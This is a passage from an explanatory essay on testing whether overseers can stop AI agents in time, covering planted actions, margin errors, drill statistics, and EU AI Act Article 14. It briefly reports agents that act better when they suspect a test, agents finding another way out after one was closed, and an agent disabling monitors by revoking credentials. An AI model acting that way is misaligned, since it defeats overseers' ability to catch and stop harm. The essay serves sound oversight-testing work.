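|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises the alarm | Immediate | 3 min |
| Alert waits for a reviewer | None | 5 min |
| Reviewer decides | 8 min | 6 min |
| Cancellation takes effect | 1 min | 2 min |
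| Total | 9 min | 16 min |

The payment leaves one minute before the cancellation takes effect, so the true margin is minus one minute, seven minutes less than reported. Timing only the reviewer would have wrongly suggested that the margin was safe, because she was faster than expected. Recording the difference between reported and true margins for every planted action, including those that overseers stop in time, shows whether the harness usually overestimates the margin and by how much.

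The tester can also plant an action to find out whether the harness fails to list some actions. For example, the tester can use the agent's account to pass a deletion to a scheduled job, then check whether the deletion appears among the pending actions.

### False assurance and needless holds

The most dangerous error is false assurance, in which the reported margin is positive but the intervention then fails. Because the margin is positive, the harness lets the action run and a reviewer may deal with something else first. The opposite error is a needless hold, in which the harness stops an action even though overseers could have prevented or undone any harm in time.

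| Reported margin | Overseers would be in time | Overseers would be too late |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, so the action runs | Correct | False assurance |
| Negative, so the harness holds the action | Needless hold | Correct |

The tester can observe false assurance directly in the tests, but not needless holds, because a held action never runs. To find needless holds, the tester can release a sample of held actions in a copy of the system and see whether overseers manage to undo them.

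Suppose a deployer plants 100 actions. The harness reports a positive margin for 70 of them, but overseers are too late for three of those, so the rate of false assurance is 3 out of 70, or 4.3 per cent. Dividing by all 100 would understate the rate as 3 per cent. The harness holds the other 30 actions. In the copy, overseers would have been in time for 12 of these, so the rate of needless holds is 12 out of 30, or 40 per cent.

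Adding a buffer to the time required reduces false assurance but leads to more needless holds. A harness that held every action would never give false assurance, so a deployer has to report the rates of both false assurance and needless holds. Even when a delay does no harm, reviewers have to release each needless hold, and a longer queue can make them late for the actions that matter.

### How many drills are enough

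If 60 drills in a row succeed, a deployer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 5 per cent, by the same formula as for failed recovery attempts. A failure along the way doesn't make the target unreachable, but it raises the number of drills:

| Failures seen | Drills needed to show a rate below 5% | Drills needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
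| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

These numbers apply only if the deployer sets the number of drills in advance. Suppose the true failure rate is 5 per cent and the deployer keeps running batches of 60 until one has no failures. Each batch has a 4.6 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 38 per cent. If a failure leads to a genuine repair, the count should start again, because the earlier drills tested a different procedure.

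A good system can also fail the test. A system with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has only a 55 per cent chance of passing every drill in a test of 60. For an even chance of passing every drill in a test of 299, it would need a true failure rate of about 0.23 per cent.

The same arithmetic helps to estimate how long overseers need to respond. The slowest of 59 independent response times has a 95 per cent chance of being above the true 95th percentile, so a cautious deployer could subtract that time from the time available to get the margin. With only ten response times, the chance is 40 per cent.

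Drills with large margins provide little evidence about close cases. If 50 of 60 successful drills had days to spare and ten had minutes, only those ten test close cases directly, and ten successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent. It makes sense to run most of the drills where the reported margin is small, and to give the failure rate for small margins separately.

At one drill a week, 60 drills take 14 months and 299 take almost six years, by which time the agent, tools and staff will have changed. A program can run hundreds of restorations, provided they vary in data, timing and type of deletion, but reviewers' time is expensive. A deployer might therefore settle for showing that at most 1 per cent of restorations fail and at most 5 per cent of reviews are late. Even if nothing else could go wrong, the whole response could then fail up to 6 per cent of the time.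 Planted actions are needed to find other kinds of failure.

### Why drills can mislead

Reviewers who expect a drill do better than they would on an ordinary day. Keeping the date secret helps, but if harmful actions appear every week in drills and only once a year in reality, reviewers will still be more alert than they would be at the real rate. Frequent drills can also slow reviewers down, because someone who has answered 50 false emergencies may assume that the next one is another drill and delay responding. Comparing the first drill after a quiet month with those in a busy series would give some idea of how large these effects are.

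Agents may also recognise tests. If a tester waits for the agent to misbehave, an agent that suspects a test may behave unusually well, leaving the overseers nothing to practise on. Inserting the call through the harness avoids this problem because the call runs whatever the agent believes. But a single inserted call leaves out what a misbehaving agent might do next. OpenAI's agents found another way out after the company closed the first, and stopping one planted payment doesn't show that an overseer could keep up with an agent that tries again. Replaying a whole recorded incident in a test environment is more realistic, although the recorded agent can't react to the overseer.

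The hardest problem is that testers can plant only the harms they think of. Srikumar, in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, points out that constraints on agents depend on people predicting the failures, whereas monitoring exists for failures they can't predict. Planted actions depend on prediction too. Sixty successes put an upper bound on the failure rate only for harms like the planted ones, and the rare harm that most worries the deployer may be of another kind.

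A real incident may also disable the tools that overseers need. The NRC warns that one failed power supply can make several instruments wrong at once, and that their readings may look normal because they agree. Similarly, an agent that revokes the wrong credential could shut off the monitor, lock out the reviewer and freeze the reported margin at its last positive value. A drill that plants a €1 payment leaves these tools working, so some drills should disable one, such as the company's chat system or the usual login, to see whether overseers can still stop the agent.

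Adding extra time to drill results can cover part of what drills miss. In the payment example, doubling the nine minutes for review and cancellation to 18 would change the reported margin from plus six minutes to minus three. The harness would then hold the payment, which would have been the right decision in the test above. But the nuclear panel doubled the time of a single crew, partly because other crews might be slower. A 95th percentile from many reviewers already covers much of that variation, so doubling it would count some of the same uncertainty twice. The factor of two also came from judgments about fuses and valves. A deployer would do better to compare its drills with its real incidents and near misses, and add the difference to the drill time.

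### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The article sets no time limit for the overseer to respond or for the system to halt. A button that takes effect ten minutes after an agent has sent a payment would fit the wording about stopping, although a regulator might well decide that such oversight isn't effective.

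The requirement doesn't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, it will apply from 2 August 2028. Even then, it won't cover many agents. For example, a coding agent that maintains a car rental database, like the one at PocketOS, probably doesn't count as high-risk.

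Technical standards could supply the missing number. Under the Act, regulators presume that a system complies if it follows an official European standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that the only standard published so far concerns quality management. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, and that compliance tests will be complex. Timed drills would test only part of compliance, since the Act also expects overseers to understand the system's limits and to stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much.

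*Article 14 at runtime*, a post promoting an open-source tool on a European Commission discussion forum, argues that a deployer should record a decision and a reason for every consequential action an agent attempts, because monthly averages and unread logs don't amount to oversight. These records would also let a tester compare the reported margin with what happened. In a reply, Remy Wehrung objects that the first question is why anyone gave the agent permission to read, export and delete data. This matters for the margin because an agent that can't delete anything needs no margin for deletions.

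The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (September 2025) is non-binding guidance with contributors from universities, civil society and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft. It recommends automated monitoring that halts an agent or alerts a person, with more monitoring when the stakes are high, the actions are hard to reverse or the agent has wide abilities, such as choosing its own tools. It also recommends checks before actions, during them and across several steps, because no single check catches everything. The framework's summary does not specify a response time.

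The summary lists deleting data, sending messages and starting financial transactions as irreversible. This is a sensible default, but it treats a deletion with a tested 48-hour undo window the same as one with no undo window. A restore drill can show whether a deletion can be undone. It can also show that an action labelled reversible isn't, which is the more dangerous mistake.

Deployers may lack the records to run such tests. A later Partnership on AI report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, finds that software frameworks for building agents don't consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring. If the logs don't show when an alert arrived, when a person gave the stop command and when the last call took effect, a deployer can't tell whether the intervention in a failed drill came a minute or an hour too late.
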